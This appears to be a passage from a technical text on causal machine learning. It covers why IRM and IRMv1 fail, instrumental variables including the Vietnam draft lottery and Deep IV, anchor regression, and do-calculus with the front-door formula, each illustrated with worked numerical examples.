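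The obvious remedy is to collect training environments that together cover the range of backgrounds found in deployment, but Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that ERM should then do just as well as IRM.

### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

With squared error, IRM requires a prediction of h to be right on average, for every value h and in every environment. IRMv1 checks much less. Its gradient penalty is zero whenever a prediction φ satisfies

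E[φ²] = E[φY]

in each environment, which is a single equation per environment. Kamath and colleagues show how much this condition can miss, using an example with only two inputs.

The label Y, the digit X₁ and the colour X₂ each take the values +1 and −1. The digit disagrees with the label in 10% of cases everywhere. The colour disagrees with it in a fraction β of cases, which is 20% in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% at test. Consider predictors that output a when both inputs are +1, b when the digit is +1 and the colour −1, and −a and −b for the opposite inputs. IRMv1's condition becomes

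a²(0.9 − 0.8β) + b²(0.1 + 0.8β) = a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1).

Both sides of the equation are linear in β, so a pair (a, b) that satisfies it for two values of β satisfies it for all of them. Adding more environments of this kind therefore does not rule out any more solutions. The equation has four solutions. One always predicts zero, and another, a = b = 0.8, ignores colour and is the invariant predictor. The other two use colour, and one of these, a = 0.956 and b = 0.294, has the lowest training error of the four.

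This predictor satisfies the condition because the effects of its errors on the gradient cancel exactly. In the first training environment, the average label is 0.946 when digit and colour are both +1, and 0.385 when only the digit is +1. The predictor outputs 0.956 and 0.294, so it is too high in the first case and too low in the second. In the second environment the averages are 0.929 and 0.5, and the effects cancel again. The predictor violates the full IRM constraint, however, because the average label for the same output differs between the environments.

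| Predictor | Loss, training environment 1 | Loss, training environment 2 | Loss, test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with unlimited λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The loss is half the mean squared error. IRMv1 has a higher test loss than ERM, and increasing λ raises it further, because the solution moves steadily from ERM's towards the one in the table. However, only the confidence of the predictions gets worse. The first three predictors all have the same sign as the digit, so their yes-or-no guesses are right 90% of the time even at test.

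Kamath and colleagues then trained 100 networks per method on coloured digits with the same proportions. IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, so IRMv1 failed less badly in practice than the theory predicts. With the original Colored MNIST proportions, IRMv1 clearly beat ERM. But when they chose among the IRMv1 networks by the training objective, the one they chose did worse at test than always predicting zero.

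Finite samples cause a related problem. Lopez-Paz calls IRM "doubly underspecified" in practice, because the learner has data from only some of the environments and only finitely many examples from each. Kamath and colleagues illustrate the effect of sampling with three environments where the digit disagrees with the label 25% of the time and the colour disagrees 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. At these rates, IRMv1's exact condition leads to the invariant predictor. When they shifted the rates by half a percentage point or less, as sampling might, it led to the predictor that is always zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes that such objectives can fail by collapsing onto features that are invariant but uninformative. A moderate λ tolerates some sampling noise, but there is no accepted rule for choosing λ.

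In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025) learn the penalty's weight during training. One set of parameters adjusts the weight to strengthen the penalty, while the representation adapts to lower the total loss. They report better results than with a fixed weight in most of their experiments. But no choice of weight can exclude a predictor for which all the gradients are zero, as in the two-input example.

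Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, change the condition itself. They hold constant the average prediction given the label, E[φ | Y], where IRM holds constant the average label given the prediction. Their practical version requires only that E[φY] be equal across environments. In the two-input example,

E[φY] = 0.9a − 0.1b + β(b − a),

which is the same for two values of β only if a = b. The predictor must then ignore colour, and minimising the training error gives a = b = 0.8, the invariant solution. For linear problems, Huh and Baidya prove that the method removes all spurious features if there are more environments than spurious dimensions. Their repair therefore fixes the penalty but leaves the shortage of environments where it was.

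Several predictors can satisfy even the full IRM constraint. Kamath and colleagues construct environments in which two features each have a stable relation to the label. One predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. The other has a slightly lower loss in the training environments, so IRM selects it, but its loss approaches 0.50 in other environments, which is no better than always predicting zero.

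### When the label causes the features

Huh and Baidya's condition raises the question of which average should be stable, and the answer depends on the direction of causation. In causal prediction, the features cause the label, as age affects the risk of a disease. If hospitals differ only in their patients' ages, the risk at each age, P(Y | X), is the same everywhere. In anti-causal prediction, the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, and the stable quantity is P(X | Y), the distribution of the features given the label.

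Suppose that 80% of patients with influenza have a fever and 10% of other patients do. At a clinic where half the patients have influenza, 89% of feverish patients have it. At a clinic where a tenth of patients have influenza, 47% of feverish patients have it. Influenza causes fever in the same way at both clinics, but IRM would discard fever as a feature because P(influenza | fever) varies. Requiring a stable P(X | Y) instead would discard age as a predictor of disease wherever local populations differ in age, because the ages of the sick would differ too.

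If P(Y) is the same in every environment, a feature with a stable P(X | Y) also has a stable P(Y | X), so the direction of causation does not matter. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume this in their model, and Huh and Baidya need the assumption to apply their analysis to features that cause the label.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* that IRM can also fail when the environment strongly affects both the label and the spurious feature. For example, suppose one country is all grass and 90% of its animals are cows, while another is all sand and 90% of its animals are camels. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" is right 90% of the time in both. Because no background occurs in both countries, IRM cannot compare what the same background predicts in each, and the rule satisfies its constraint. Guo and colleagues add a second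 requirement, that the features have the same distribution in every environment given the label. The background fails this requirement because cows stand on grass in one country and on sand in the other.

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to select the right invariance from the data. Their method, SaCRL, considers three causal structures. If the label causes the features (an anti-causal structure), the features should be independent of the environment given the label. If the features cause the label, possibly with confounding among the features, the label should be independent of the environment given the features, which is the kind of invariance used in IRM. If a hidden variable affects both the label and some of its consequences, the features should be unconditionally independent of the environment.

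SaCRL measures how badly the current representation violates each condition, using a statistic V that is zero only under independence. It then weights condition k in proportion to exp(−βV_k), where β rises during training, so most of the penalty comes from the condition closest to holding. This is meant to favour the true structure's condition, because a representation can satisfy that condition and still predict well, whereas satisfying a wrong one requires discarding useful information. Training starts from ERM's solution to avoid a representation that discards everything, which would also satisfy at least two of the conditions.

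When Behnam and Wang simulated data from known structures, SaCRL identified the anti-causal one in 68% of runs with 500 samples and in 95% with 5,000. The number of environments mattered too. In one simulation with 2,000 samples, the success rate was 72% with two environments and 89% with three. The authors recommend at least three, but Colored MNIST has only two for training. They treat it as anti-causal, because the label determines the colour, and report these accuracies on the test environment:

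| Method | Invariance it enforces | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 27.2% |
| IRM | Label given features | 21.3% |
| V-REx | Equal errors | 24.3% |
| CIRCE | Features given label | 10.3% |
| SaCRL | Selected from the data | 45.2% |

Behnam and Wang's explanation for IRM's low score, that it enforces the wrong invariance, is doubtful. In Colored MNIST the two labels are about equally common in every environment, so either kind of invariance would keep the digit and reject the colour. CIRCE, which enforces the invariance they consider correct, did worst. The gap of about 6 points between IRM and ERM could also be chance, since the scores had standard deviations of 11 to 13 points over five runs. SaCRL's lead over ERM is larger, at 18 points, but guessing would have scored 50%.

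The training budget is a more likely reason for the low scores. IRM reached 66.9% on this task in 2019, and *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) reports 66.4% for IRM and 14.5% for ERM. Behnam and Wang gave all methods the same limited budget, with 5,000 images from each training environment, and searched penalty weights only between 0.5 and 5, whereas Kamath and colleagues used a weight of a million when they ranked their IRMv1 networks. If IRM's weight came from the narrow range, its penalty was probably too weak to overcome the colour shortcut. The table is therefore evidence about these methods under one small budget. It does not overturn the 2019 result, and SaCRL's 45.2% cannot be meaningfully compared with IRM's 66.9%.

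### Missing environment labels

All these methods need to know which environment each example came from, and many data sets do not record it. Lin and colleagues prove that the pooled data alone cannot replace this information. Their example again has two binary features. In one version, X₁ matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, while X₂ matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. In the other version, X₂ matches the label 85% of the time in both, while X₁ matches it 80% and 70% of the time. When the environments are equally large and somebody pools them, both versions give exactly the same joint distribution:

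| | X₂ matches the label | X₂ does not |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ matches the label | 63.75% | 11.25% |
| X₁ does not | 21.25% | 3.75% |

The stable feature is X₁ in one version and X₂ in the other, so no algorithm given only the pooled data can identify it correctly in both. A method that infers environments must therefore add an assumption. EIIL, by Creager and colleagues, trains an ERM model and uses it to divide the data into environments. This works if the ERM model relies mainly on the spurious feature. Lin and colleagues tested EIIL on Colored MNIST, which has the first version's proportions, and on MCOLOR, a variant with the second version's proportions, in which colour is stable and the digit's shape is spurious.

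| Method | Knows the environments | Test accuracy, Colored MNIST | Test accuracy, MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL succeeded on Colored MNIST only because the stable feature was weaker than the spurious one. On MCOLOR, the ERM model already relied on the stable feature, and EIIL removed that reliance.

Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, uses an additional variable Z, such as the time or place of each observation. It searches for the division of the data by Z that makes the invariance penalty as large as possible, and trains the representation to keep the penalty small even then. For the selection of features, and under some regularity assumptions, they prove that ZIN finds the invariant features if two conditions hold, and that it can fail if either does not:

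- Given the invariant features, no division of the data by Z provides further information about the label.
- For every spurious feature, some division by Z changes its relation to the label.

The first condition excludes any Z that is a direct cause or effect of the label. It also excludes divisions that depend on the label, or that assign each example to an environment individually, as EIIL's do. Testing this condition directly requires already knowing the invariant features, so the choice of Z depends on knowledge of how the data arose.

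In two of Lin and colleagues' experiments, ZIN performed worse when Z was poorly chosen. In the first, they trained models to recognise smiles in celebrity photographs selected so that smiling was correlated with gender. With a single annotation as Z, such as whether the person looked young, ZIN's accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6%, the same as ERM's. With seven annotations it rose to 67.3%, compared with 75.0% for IRM when given the gender labels. In the second, they classified land cover from satellite data, training outside Africa and testing on Africa. Accuracy was 66.1% with location as Z but 62.5% with climate. Climate violates the first condition because it carries information about what grows on the land.

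*Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) raises a similar objection to methods for graph data that infer environments by clustering, since the clusters may not match the real environments. Its method does without environment labels and uses another signal to try to identify the causal parts of a graph, which requires its own assumptions.

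## Instrumental variables and anchor regression

Invariant risk minimisation and related methods may have no stable relation to find if a hidden confounder affects both a feature and the outcome. The back-door formula cannot adjust for the confounder either, because it is unmeasured. Economists address this problem with an instrument, an outside variable that changes the cause of interest for reasons unrelated to the confounder. *Instrumental Variables in Causal Inference and Machine Learning* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Philip Wright's 1928 study of tariffs on animal and vegetable oils.

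### The draft lottery

Men with poor civilian prospects were probably more likely to enlist, so comparing the earnings of veterans and other men does not show how much military service changes earnings. *Lifetime Earnings and the Vietnam Era Draft Lottery* (Angrist, 1990) instead uses the lotteries that decided whom the United States could draft during the Vietnam War. A televised drawing gave each birthday a random number from 1 to 365. The Defense Department called men in numerical order, up to a ceiling that it announced later in the year. Men with numbers up to the ceiling, which was 195 for those born in 1950, were "draft-eligible".

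Eligibility is an instrument for military service if it meets three conditions:

- Relevance: eligibility changes a man's chance of serving.
- Exclusion: eligibility affects earnings only through service.
- Independence: eligibility and earnings have no common cause.

Civilian prospects may still affect both service and earnings, so the graph is

eligibility → service → earnings, with service ← prospects → earnings.

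The random drawing ensures independence. Courts that assign cases to judges at random create a similar instrument. Angrist could also check independence in part, because eligibility should not affect earnings before the draft. In 1969, eligible white men born in 1950 earned $2 less than ineligible ones, with a standard error of $35. In 1971, they earned $326 less, with a standard error of $47.

About 35% of the eligible men in this group served, compared with 19% of the ineligible, a gap of 15.9 points. In 1981 the eligible men earned $488 less on average, after a correction for a cap on recorded earnings. If service explains the whole difference, its cost to a man who served was

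$488 / 0.159 ≈ $3,070 a year.

In 1978 prices this is about $2,200, with a standard error of $1,070. Across several birth years, Angrist estimated that white veterans lost roughly 15% of their earnings in the early 1980s. He found no statistically significant effect for other veterans.

### The Wald ratio

Angrist's calculation is known as the Wald ratio. For an instrument Z and a treatment X that each take the values 0 and 1, it is

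effect = (E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (P(X = 1 | Z = 1) − P(X = 1 | Z = 0)).

Suppose an instrument raises the share of people treated from 30% to 50% and the average outcome from 10 to 11. The effect of treatment is then 1/0.2 = 5.

This follows from writing the outcome as Y = α + βX + U, where U contains everything else that affects Y, including the hidden confounder. Moving Z from 0 to 1 changes the average outcome by 0.2β plus any change in the average of U. Exclusion and independence together make that change zero, so 0.2β = 1. This holds however strongly U and X are correlated.

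This derivation assumes the treatment has the same effect β on everyone. When effects differ, the estimate depends on whose treatment the instrument changed. Wu and colleagues distinguish four groups: always-takers, who take the treatment whatever the value of Z; never-takers, who never take it; compliers, who take it only when Z = 1; and defiers, who take it only when Z = 0. If there are no defiers, the example has 30% always-takers, 50% never-takers and 20% compliers. The instrument changes nothing for always-takers and never-takers, so the whole rise of 1 comes from the compliers, whose average effect must be 5. Economists call the compliers' average effect the local average treatment effect. The data contain no information about the effect on the other 80%.

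Defiers can make the ratio meaningless. Suppose 25% of people are compliers with an effect of 4 and 5% are defiers with an effect of 0. The instrument raises treatment by 20 percentage points and the average outcome by 1, so the ratio is 1/0.2 = 5, even though nobody's effect exceeds 4. Researchers also can't identify individual compliers, because they observe each person's treatment choice under only one value of the instrument.

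In the draft lottery, the compliers are men who served because of their lottery number. Many other men would have volunteered anyway, and Angrist notes that the lottery does not identify the effect of service on them. The estimate also applies only to a particular period. Angrist, Chen and Song (2011), in *Long-Term Consequences of Vietnam-Era Conscription*, followed earnings through 2007 and found that the earnings penalty was no longer substantial by the early 1990s.

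A random draft lottery does not guarantee that the exclusion restriction holds. Students could avoid the draft by staying in college, and a low number gave them more reason to do so. The lottery would then affect earnings through education as well as through service. Angrist considers this perhaps the most serious threat to his estimate. He argues that, since education tends to raise earnings, the true loss from service would be larger than his estimate.

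Dividing by a small number magnifies such violations. Suppose the true effect in the example is 4, and the instrument also raises the outcome directly by 0.2. The average outcome then rises by 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 = 1, and the ratio is 1 / 0.2 = 5, so a direct effect of 0.2 produces an error of 1. With Angrist's gap of 15.9 points, each dollar of direct effect would shift the estimate by about six dollars.

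### Two-stage least squares and Deep IV

Two-stage least squares extends the Wald ratio to measured covariates and to several instruments. The first stage regresses the treatment on the instrument to obtain predicted treatments X̂, and the second regresses the outcome on X̂:

X̂ = a + bZ
Y = c + βX̂ + error.

In the example above, X̂ is 0.3 when Z = 0 and 0.5 when Z = 1. The line through the points (0.3, 10) and (0.5, 11) has a slope of 5, the same as the ratio. The second stage uses only the variation in treatment that comes from the instrument.

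Angrist used a variant of this method to get more information from the draft lottery. For most birth years, he divided the lottery numbers into 73 groups, nearly all of five consecutive numbers, and related each group's average earnings to its rate of service. His combined estimate for white men was a loss of $1,920 in 1978 prices. The standard error was $576, about half that of the single ratio for men born in 1950.

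Linear models often describe behaviour poorly. In *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks*, Hartford, Lewis and colleagues (2016) replaced both regressions in two-stage least squares with neural networks, a method they call Deep IV. In their airfare example, prices and sales both rise around holidays because demand is high, so a naive regression can suggest that higher prices increase sales. Their instrument is the cost of fuel, which affects prices and, they argue, has no other connection with demand.

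Leaving aside measured covariates, Deep IV assumes that sales are h(price) plus an error, so that

E[Y | Z] = ∫ h(x) dF(x | Z),

where F is the distribution of prices at a given fuel cost. One network learns F. The other learns h by averaging its predictions over prices drawn from F and comparing that average with actual sales. A predicted average price would not be enough. If an airline sells 90 seats at $100, 20 at $200 and 10 at $300, then a fare that is equally likely to be $100 or $300 gives average sales of 50, while the average fare of $200 gives 20.

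Hartford and colleagues point out that held-out data can test how well each network predicts. This test does not show whether the exclusion assumption holds. For example, if expensive fuel leads people to fly instead of drive, fuel costs affect demand directly, and h would be wrong even if both networks predicted perfectly on held-out data.

### Anchor regression

An airline that sets fares needs the causal effect of price. Someone who only wants to predict sales next year may do better with a mixture of causal and confounded information, provided conditions do not change too much. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, turned this compromise into a method. The anchor A is a measured variable that no other variable in the model affects, such as the source of the data. Any linear rule bX leaves a residual Y − bX, and a regression of the residual on A splits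 it into an explained part and a remainder. Anchor regression chooses b to minimise

E[(remainder)²] + γ E[(part explained by A)²].

With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method reduces to ordinary least squares. With γ = 0, it ignores any error that A explains. As γ grows without limit, the method approaches two-stage least squares with A as the instrument.

Take the model

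X = A + H + noise
Y = X + H + noise,

where H is a hidden confounder and A, H and both noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The causal effect of X on Y is 1. Substituting the equation for X into the residual gives

Y − bX = (1 − b)A + (2 − b)H + (1 − b)·(noise in X) + (noise in Y).

The part explained by A is (1 − b)A, so the objective is

(2 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + γ(1 − b)².

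Setting its derivative to zero gives

b = 1 + 1/(2 + γ).

The coefficient is 1.5 when γ = 0 and 1.33 when γ = 1, which is ordinary regression. As γ goes to infinity, the coefficient approaches 1, which is both the instrumental estimate and the causal effect.

If the variance of A changes to v at test time while everything else stays the same, the expected squared error becomes (2 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + v(1 − b)². This is the training objective with v in place of γ, so the predictor trained with a given γ is the best linear rule when A has variance γ at test time.

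| | Test error, v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 5 | v = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 (b = 1.5) | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 6.50 |
| γ = 1 (b = 1.33) | 1.56 | 1.67 | 2.11 | 3.78 |
| γ = 5 (b = 1.14) | 1.76 | 1.78 | 1.86 | 2.16 |
| Unlimited γ (b = 1) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The causal coefficient has the same error in every column because its residual does not depend on A. For small shifts, it predicts Y less accurately than a coefficient that also uses the information X carries about H, since H helps to predict Y. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove the general result for linear models, that anchor regression minimises the worst-case error over all shifts in the directions in which A moved the training data, provided their squared size is at most γ times that of the shifts A produced there.

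The anchor regression theorem does not require A to be a valid instrument. Suppose A also affects Y directly, so that Y = X + A + H + noise. The coefficient is now 2 − 1/(2 + γ), which approaches 2 as γ grows, twice the true causal effect of 1. But with a coefficient of 2, the residual is the noise in Y minus the noise in X, and its variance is 2 however much A shifts. Predictions can therefore remain stable even when the exclusion restriction fails and the causal estimate is wrong, provided that A's effect on X and its direct effect on Y are the same at test time as in training.

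### Environments as instruments

If the anchor is an environment label, such as hospital or year, the part of the residual it explains is the average residual in each environment. A large γ therefore forces the predictions to be right on average in every environment. Anchor regression ignores differences in noise between environments, while invariant causal prediction and risk extrapolation are sensitive to them.

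Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, tested anchor regression on nine databases covering 400,000 intensive-care patients. Their main anchor was the database a patient came from, and they added a version based on decision trees. With γ above 1, the tree version cut the squared error in predicting creatinine, a marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead by about 3% at a Chinese children's hospital and by about 1% in four other databases. Such gains can matter because, for some targets, a model trained only on local patients would have needed about twice as many patients to match the anchor method at its best as to match the same model without the anchor penalty.

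However, a user has to choose γ before seeing the new hospital. Londschien and colleagues chose it by leaving out one training database at a time, which usually gave a value between 1 and 4. They considered this too small for the most unusual hospitals. The training data show how much the known hospitals differ from each other, but γ should reflect how much more the next one will differ from them. The theory also assumes equal noise everywhere, but errors varied between databases much more than the anchor penalty changed them. The method still helped when they used diagnosis codes as anchors, although these violate the requirement that nothing in the model affect A. Staff typically assign the codes at the end of a stay, so they depend on the patient's illness.

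Comparing averages is useless if environments differ only in how much their variables spread. Bellot and van der Schaar (2022), in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*, use another consequence of hidden confounding. In the anchor example, let A be unmeasured, with variance 1 in one environment and 2 in another. The best coefficients on X are 1.33 and 1.25, so IRM would reject X as unstable. But at the causal coefficient, E[X(Y − X)] equals 1 in both environments, because the confounder contributes the same amount to each. Equating E[X(Y − bX)] across environments and solving for b gives

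b = (difference in E[XY]) / (difference in E[X²]) = (5 − 4) / (4 − 3) = 1.

This is a Wald ratio with the environment as the instrument. It recovers the effect only if the confounder behaves the same way in both environments. In Bellot and van der Schaar's own simulation, the true coefficients on two features were 0 and 1. Their condition gave estimates of 0.01 and 0.95, compared with 0.14 and 0.62 for risk extrapolation and 0.75 and −0.76 for IRM.

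Saengkyongam, Henckel and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Independent Instruments*, take the idea further by requiring the whole distribution of the residual to be independent of the instrument. Two-stage least squares requires only that the two be uncorrelated. Their example is

X = ZU + noise
Y = X + U + noise,

where U is hidden and all the independent variables have mean 0 and variance 1. Z changes the spread of X but leaves its average at zero, so the first stage finds nothing. For a candidate effect θ, the variance of Y − θX at a given Z is

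(1 + (1 − θ)Z)² + (1 − θ)² + 1.

This is the same for every Z only if θ = 1, the true effect. HSIC-X trains a model to minimise a measure of dependence between the residual and the instrument, which is zero only when the two are independent.

They also prove a robustness result that holds even if the data cannot identify the causal function. If a predictor's residuals are independent of Z, its expected error stays the same when the distribution of Z changes, as long as Z takes no values outside its training range. If Z is a hospital label, the result covers a new mix of the same hospitals but not a new hospital. Anchor regression extends to larger shifts, but it relies on linearity.

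Saengkyongam and colleagues used data from 3,010 men to estimate the effect of a year of education on the logarithm of wages, with growing up near a four-year college as the instrument. Two-stage least squares gave 0.142, with a 95% interval from 0.050 to 0.273. HSIC-X gave 0.160, with a narrower interval from 0.097 to 0.208. The extra precision depends on the additional assumption that education has the same effect on everyone. If the effect varied between men, the spread of the residuals would depend on education, and therefore on the instrument, even if the instrument were valid.

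### Is exclusion plausible for environments?

For images, it is often unclear what the treatment is. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Instrumental Variable-Driven Domain Generalization with Unobserved Confounders*, use the pictures from one domain as instruments for the pictures from another. The first stage predicts the features of one domain from those of the other, and the second predicts labels from the result. In their causal graph, pictures of animals in two domains share a stable factor, such as the animal's size and limbs, which affects the label only through the picture. But an animal's species is fixed before anyone photographs it. If the animal itself determines the label, the instrument is related to the label by a path that avoids the picture, and exclusion fails. The method also has to match pictures across the two domains, and matching them by class would make the instrument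 depend on the label.

*CIV-DG* (Bai, Su and Nie, 2026) uses the hospital as an instrument in medical imaging. Because hospitals treat different kinds of patients, it requires independence only among patients with the same demographics D, which makes the hospital a conditional instrument. One network predicts the diagnosis from the image and D. A second network, the critic, searches for functions of hospital and demographics that are correlated with the prediction errors within a demographic group, and the first network learns to remove those correlations.

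The method reached an AUC of 84.2% on chest X-rays from three sources, each held out in turn, compared with 80.1% for ERM and 83.5% for the best rival. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with a condition above one without it. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from five centres, the method's worst-group accuracy was 70.5%, compared with 55.2% for ERM, 63.5% for a version that did not condition on D, and 69.9% for the best rival. The difference from the best rival is within the variation between runs. The demographic variable for these slides was synthetic.

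Bai and colleagues' causal justification is weaker than their results. In their equations, the patient's true condition causes both the image and the label, and the image does not cause the label. A correct instrumental-variable estimate of the image's effect on the label would therefore be zero, which is no use for diagnosis. In practice, the penalty pushes average errors toward equality across hospitals within each demographic group. This is much like anchor regression, which can improve robustness without a valid instrument.

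Exclusion would also fail if hospitals recorded the same condition differently, because the hospital would then affect the label directly. Independence is doubtful too, because Bai and colleagues note that specialist hospitals receive more of the complex and rare cases, but for the chest X-rays they condition only on age and gender. Their equations imply that, among patients of the same age and gender, every hospital should have the same rate of each diagnosis. This could be checked, but they do not report the comparison, and referral of difficult cases would make the rates differ.

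### Testing an instrument

Relevance is the easiest condition to test, because the first stage involves only measured variables. Among white men born in 1950, draft eligibility raised military service by 15.9 percentage points (standard error 4.0). Among other men born that year, the rise was 6.0 points (standard error 8.5). The true rise in the second group could be zero or negative, so an effect estimate that divides by it could have almost any size and either sign. Better records can solve this problem. For white men born in 1951, a survey and administrative records both showed a rise of 13.6 points, but the standard error was 4.3 in the survey and 0.6 in the administrative records.

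No test can confirm exclusion and independence, which Wu and colleagues call inherently untestable, but some tests can refute them. When there are more instruments than effects to estimate, an over-identification test compares the estimates from different instruments, which should agree if the instruments are valid and the effect is the same for everyone. Angrist used many groups of lottery numbers as instruments and got a test statistic of 630, when only a value well above 873 would have been evidence against them. He warns that a test with so many instruments may have little power to detect a problem.

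Estimates from different instruments can also agree because they share the same error. Suppose men avoid the draft by staying in school, which raises their earnings in proportion to their risk of service. If a group's rate of service is higher by Δp, its earnings change by βΔp through service and by δΔp through education. Every pair of groups gives the same estimate, β + δ, so the test does not detect the bias δ. Valid instruments can also disagree, because they can change treatment for different people, whom the treatment affects differently. A sensitivity analysis can instead calculate how large an instrument's direct effect on the outcome would have to be to overturn the conclusion.

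Pearl's instrumental inequality works with a single instrument, provided the treatment takes only a few values. For each treatment x, a valid instrument must satisfy

Σ_y max_z P(X = x, Y = y | Z = z) ≤ 1.

Suppose that when Z = 0, 80% of people go untreated and recover, and when Z = 1, 60% go untreated and do not recover. If Z were a valid instrument, at least 80% of the population would recover without treatment and at least 60% would not. These shares sum to 1.4, which exceeds the instrumental inequality's limit of 1, so Z is invalid. For a continuous treatment, such as the brightness of a pixel, the inequality cannot detect an invalid instrument because each exact value has probability zero.

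An invalid instrument can easily pass. In the earlier example of two hospitals, 80% of patients at A and 20% at B get the drug, and overall recovery is 48% at A and 82% at B. Using the hospital as an instrument for the drug gives

(48% − 82%) / (80% − 20%) = −0.57,

a harm of 57 points from a drug that helps by 10 points in each hospital. Independence fails because severity affects both the choice of hospital and recovery. Yet the sum in Pearl's inequality is 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80 for patients on the drug and 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80 for the others, so the inequality does not reject the hospital as an instrument.

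## Do-calculus and transporting results between populations

We can use an instrument to estimate an effect despite a hidden confounder only under assumptions that a causal graph does not express, such as the absence of defiers. Some graphs let us compute an effect without such assumptions, even though the confounder stays hidden. Do-calculus is a set of three rules for finding the formula for the effect when one exists. With the same rules, we can determine when a result from one population applies in another, and which parts of a predictor should still work at a new hospital.

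### The three rules

Pearl introduced the rules of do-calculus in a 1994 conference paper, *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*. Each rule rewrites an expression that contains do(x), and it applies if X and W together d-separate Y from Z in a copy of the graph with certain arrows removed. X contains the variables already set by intervention, and W contains any other variables we have observed.

Rule 1 lets us ignore an observation:

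By the first rule of do-calculus, P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X.

This is ordinary d-separation, applied to the graph that the intervention leaves behind.

Rule 2 lets us exchange an action for an observation:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w)
if X and W separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and out of Z.

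Once the arrows out of Z are gone, any association left between Z and Y must come from something other than Z's effects, such as a common cause. If no association is left, observing Z = z gives the same distribution for Y as setting Z to z. Back-door adjustment relies on this rule.

Rule 3 lets us drop an action:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w)
if X and W separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X or Z.

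Here the removed arrows are those through which other variables influence Z, so any remaining association would have to come from Z's effects. However, if a member of Z is an ancestor of something in W, the arrows into that member stay, because conditioning on an effect of Z can make Z's causes dependent, as with the two infections at the clinic.

### The front-door formula

Pearl's example is smoking and lung cancer. The tobacco industry suggested that an unobserved genotype might cause both cancer and a craving for nicotine. If smoking acts on cancer only through tar in the lungs, the graph is

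smoking → tar → cancer, with smoking ← genotype → cancer.

Nobody has measured the genotype, so back-door adjustment is impossible. But suppose somebody has measured the tar. Writing x for smoking, z for tar and y for cancer, the derivation takes seven steps:

1. P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)). This is ordinary probability.
2. P(z | do(x)) = P(z | x), by Rule 2. Without the arrow out of smoking, the only path from smoking to tar goes through cancer, which is a collider and blocks it.
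3. P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | do(x), do(z)), by Rule 2. Without the arrows into smoking and out of tar, no path joins tar to cancer.
4. P(y | do(x), do(z)) = P(y | do(z)), by Rule 3. Without the arrows into smoking and into tar, no path joins smoking to cancer.
5. P(y | do(z)) = Σ_x′ P(y | x′, do(z)) P(x′ | do(z)). This is ordinary probability again, with x′ running over smokers and non-smokers.
6. P(x′ | do(z)) = P(x′), by Rule 3. Without the arrow into tar, the collider again blocks the only path between tar and smoking.
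7. P(y | x′, do(z)) = P(y | x′, z), by Rule 2. Without the arrow out of tar, the only path from tar to cancer runs back through smoking, and conditioning on smoking blocks it.

Putting the pieces together gives the front-door formula, which contains no do:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′).

To see it at work, suppose that half the population smokes, that 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have tar deposits, and that cancer rates are as follows:

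| | With tar | Without tar |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 13% | 8% |
| Non-smokers | 9% | 4% |

Smokers have a cancer rate of 12% and non-smokers 5%, a gap of 7 points. The inner sum averages each column over smokers and non-smokers, which gives 11% with tar and 6% without. If everyone smoked, the rate would be 0.8 × 11% + 0.2 × 6% = 10%. If nobody smoked, it would be 0.2 × 11% + 0.8 × 6% = 7%. Smoking therefore adds 3 points, and the genotype accounts for the other 4.

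The answer depends on there being no direct arrow from smoking to cancer. If there were no such genotype and smoking instead added 4 points of risk directly, on top of its effect through tar, every number in the table would stay the same, but the effect of smoking would be the full 7 points. Researchers therefore have to defend the missing arrow on grounds other than the data, as they do the exclusion restriction for an instrument.

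### What completeness means

If the graph and the distribution of the observed variables determine a causal effect, some sequence of Pearl's rules will produce its formula. A derivation might still fail because nobody has found that sequence. Pearl conjectured that his rules were sufficient in this sense, and two proofs appeared independently in 2006, one by Huang and Valtorta in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* and the other by Shpitser and Pearl. Huang and Valtorta also showed that Rule 1 is redundant, because Rule 2 can turn the observation into an action and Rule 3 can then remove it.

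If no sequence of do-calculus steps yields a formula for the effect, then there are two models with the same graph and the same observable data but different effects, so no other derivation can help. Polynomial-time algorithms either return a formula or report that none exists, so nobody has to search by trial and error.

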